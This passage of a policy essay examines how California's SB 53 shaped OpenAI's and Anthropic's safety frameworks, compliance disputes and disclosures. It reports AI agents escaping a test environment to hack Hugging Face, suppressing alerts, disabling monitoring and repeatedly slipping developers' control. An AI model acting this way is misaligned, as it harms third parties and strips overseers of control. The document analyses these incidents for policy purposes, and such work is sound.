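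This pattern fits the view that enforceable disclosure makes developers cautious about new safeguards. However, a document meant to satisfy several laws will tend to be general. OpenAI also had practical reasons to keep the Preparedness Framework separate, since it uses different definitions and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. Anthropic made the same division, even though it had supported SB 53 and had not yet been accused of violating it.

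### The alleged breaches by OpenAI

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, the framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

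OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and said its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It also said that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

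Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the original wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt any plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI wrote the promise when it was voluntary, and SB 53 then made the same words enforceable. The dispute does not show OpenAI omitting a safeguard because of the law. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI's mistake was promising a specific safeguard under a specific condition and not revising the promise in time. A lawyer drafting the next framework could reasonably conclude that the company should promise less. The May document fits that advice, but there is no public record of why OpenAI worded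 it that way.

Despite the general wording, OpenAI faced another accusation in September, when the Midas Project said it had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not include an assessment for loss of control.

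OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. Its framework may help its case, because it says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the results of any assessment it makes under its framework, so OpenAI would need to show that it had summarised its loss-of-control assessment in some other form. If OpenAI had never described the tiers, the Midas Project would have had little to check.

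### California's lawsuit and the price of candour

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California began an investigation, and on 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although California courts allow an unfair-competition claim to be based on a violation of another law.

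Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. He also says the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. Developers have an obvious reason to do this, because testers can't measure how well a model could perform dangerous tasks if it refuses them. The claim is therefore poor evidence of omission as defined here, but it concerns a stage of development that OpenAI's legal framework covers only partly, because the framework applies mainly to its released models.

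OpenAI's disclosures also appear in the case against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta noted the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer could take this as a warning against candid reporting.

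But OpenAI is also accused of disclosing too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

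### Competition, secrecy and the removal of Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. This is probably the best-known retreat from a specific safety promise since the state laws began to apply. Legal risk is not a convincing explanation for it, because Anthropic had put its duties under SB 53 in a separate document two months earlier.

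Competition explains the change better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a separate chapter on what the whole industry should do. Anthropic also admitted that the thresholds in earlier versions had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. If its thresholds are ambiguous, a company may be unable to tell whether it has reached the point where it promised to stop.

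The law may still have had a small influence. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by leaving in place a pause commitment it no longer expected to keep. If the law did influence the change, it made the policy more honest, but the public lost a promise it may have valued.

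The new version replaced a promise about what Anthropic would do with promises about what it would report. It added regular risk reports, rules for publishing and redacting them, outside review, and a public roadmap of safety goals, so it did not reduce disclosure across the board.

Other evidence suggests that disclosure was falling before SB 53 applied. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the set of companies and some of the questions. The index is also a poor measure of safeguards, because many of its questions concern training data, computing power and how people use the models. But IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so companies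 were making very different choices about how much to publish.

Voluntary promises were weak in the same period. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model and published its safety information about three weeks later. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that by September civil society groups were worried that Google DeepMind was using a new way of releasing models to avoid its commitments. SB 53 did not yet apply, so something else must have caused the delay. The law now requires developers to publish the safety summary by the time they release the model.

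Trade secrets are a more obvious motive for withholding information about training data than about safeguards. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they train on. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of that law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so they cannot easily cite them to justify a vague framework. Security is a stronger reason for vagueness, because an attacker could use a precise account of what a monitor misses. A developer could also redact those details, but SB 53 would require it to say what kind of information it had removed, which might itself help an attacker.

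### Disclosures that the laws produced

Legal duties have also led developers to disclose information they might have withheld. OpenAI's May framework includes tiers for loss of control, which its voluntary framework lacked. It also covers harmful manipulation of the public, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". The European rules are probably the reason it covers manipulation, since the EU code lists that as a catastrophic risk and SB 53 does not.

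According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. An ordinary duty to report incidents might not have revealed this. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody, causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or involves some kinds of deception by the model. Lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

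Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic argued that the bill would formally require practices that it and other developers already followed. If so, the law added less information than the number of new documents suggests. Its more lasting effect may be to make promises harder to withdraw. When Anthropic released its compliance plan, it said the law ensured that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments once their models became more capable. The February change to Anthropic's scaling policy was public, but that policy was voluntary, so publicity rather than SB 53 may have been enough to prevent a quiet change.

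OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to tighten security throughout development. This is evidence that developers do not always want fewer binding duties. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, gives other possible motives. OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face incident and wanted to reassure regulators and investors. It also said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that a legal requirement would impose similar costs on smaller rivals less able to bear them, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

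### Confidential filing, good-faith protection and outside checks

States could get more detail by letting developers file it confidentially. California already has companies send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, which the public cannot obtain through a records request. The state could invite developers to submit fuller descriptions of new safeguards in the same way. However, it could still act on what it learned, and doing so could make the information public. The figure of 80 incidents became public because the attorney general put it in a lawsuit. Outsiders such as the Midas Project would also be unable to check whether developers kept promises made in confidential filings.

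Protecting good-faith reports would address the fear of making a precise promise more directly. SB 53 protects honest, reasonable statements that turn out to be wrong, but not honest failures to meet a commitment. California could waive the penalty for a developer that tested a safeguard properly, reported a shortfall quickly and repaired it. In the earlier example, suppose this cut the cost of a shortfall from $11 million to $3 million, mostly for repairs and publicity. The precise promise would then be worthwhile, because its expected cost would be $0.9 million and it would bring in $2 million from customers.

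As with the safe harbours for drug data, the protection would probably have to exclude the most dangerous failures. If it had no limits, developers could advertise impressive safeguards they didn't intend to maintain. A deadline for reporting shortfalls to the state would help, because a company that hid one would lose the protection.

Officials cannot learn from either remedy whether a safeguard works. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The whistleblower rules are fairly strong. They forbid retaliation against employees responsible for addressing serious risks, and require large developers to let those employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. But employees can report a breach much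 more easily when the developer's promise was specific than when it was vague.

The law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach where developers design their own safeguards and someone else checks their claims. The state adopted the first part more fully than the second, because it dropped the audits. Audits would make precise promises riskier for a company with a weak monitor, but they would benefit a company with a good one, which could prove its claims. Customers and officials would then have more reason to be suspicious of rivals that promised only "appropriate" measures.

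*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls for a stronger system for evaluating models. It says California must decide early on, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in that decision.

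If California demands more detail without changing anything else, developers will have more promises they could break and more reason to limit them to safeguards they already trust. The state could instead ask developers to detail how they will test their safeguards, without guaranteeing the results. A developer might then promise to measure its monitor's performance every month, publish the figure and explain any fall. It could keep that promise even in a month when attackers evaded the monitor, and it would have no reason to leave a new safeguard out of its framework just because it might not work as well as hoped.
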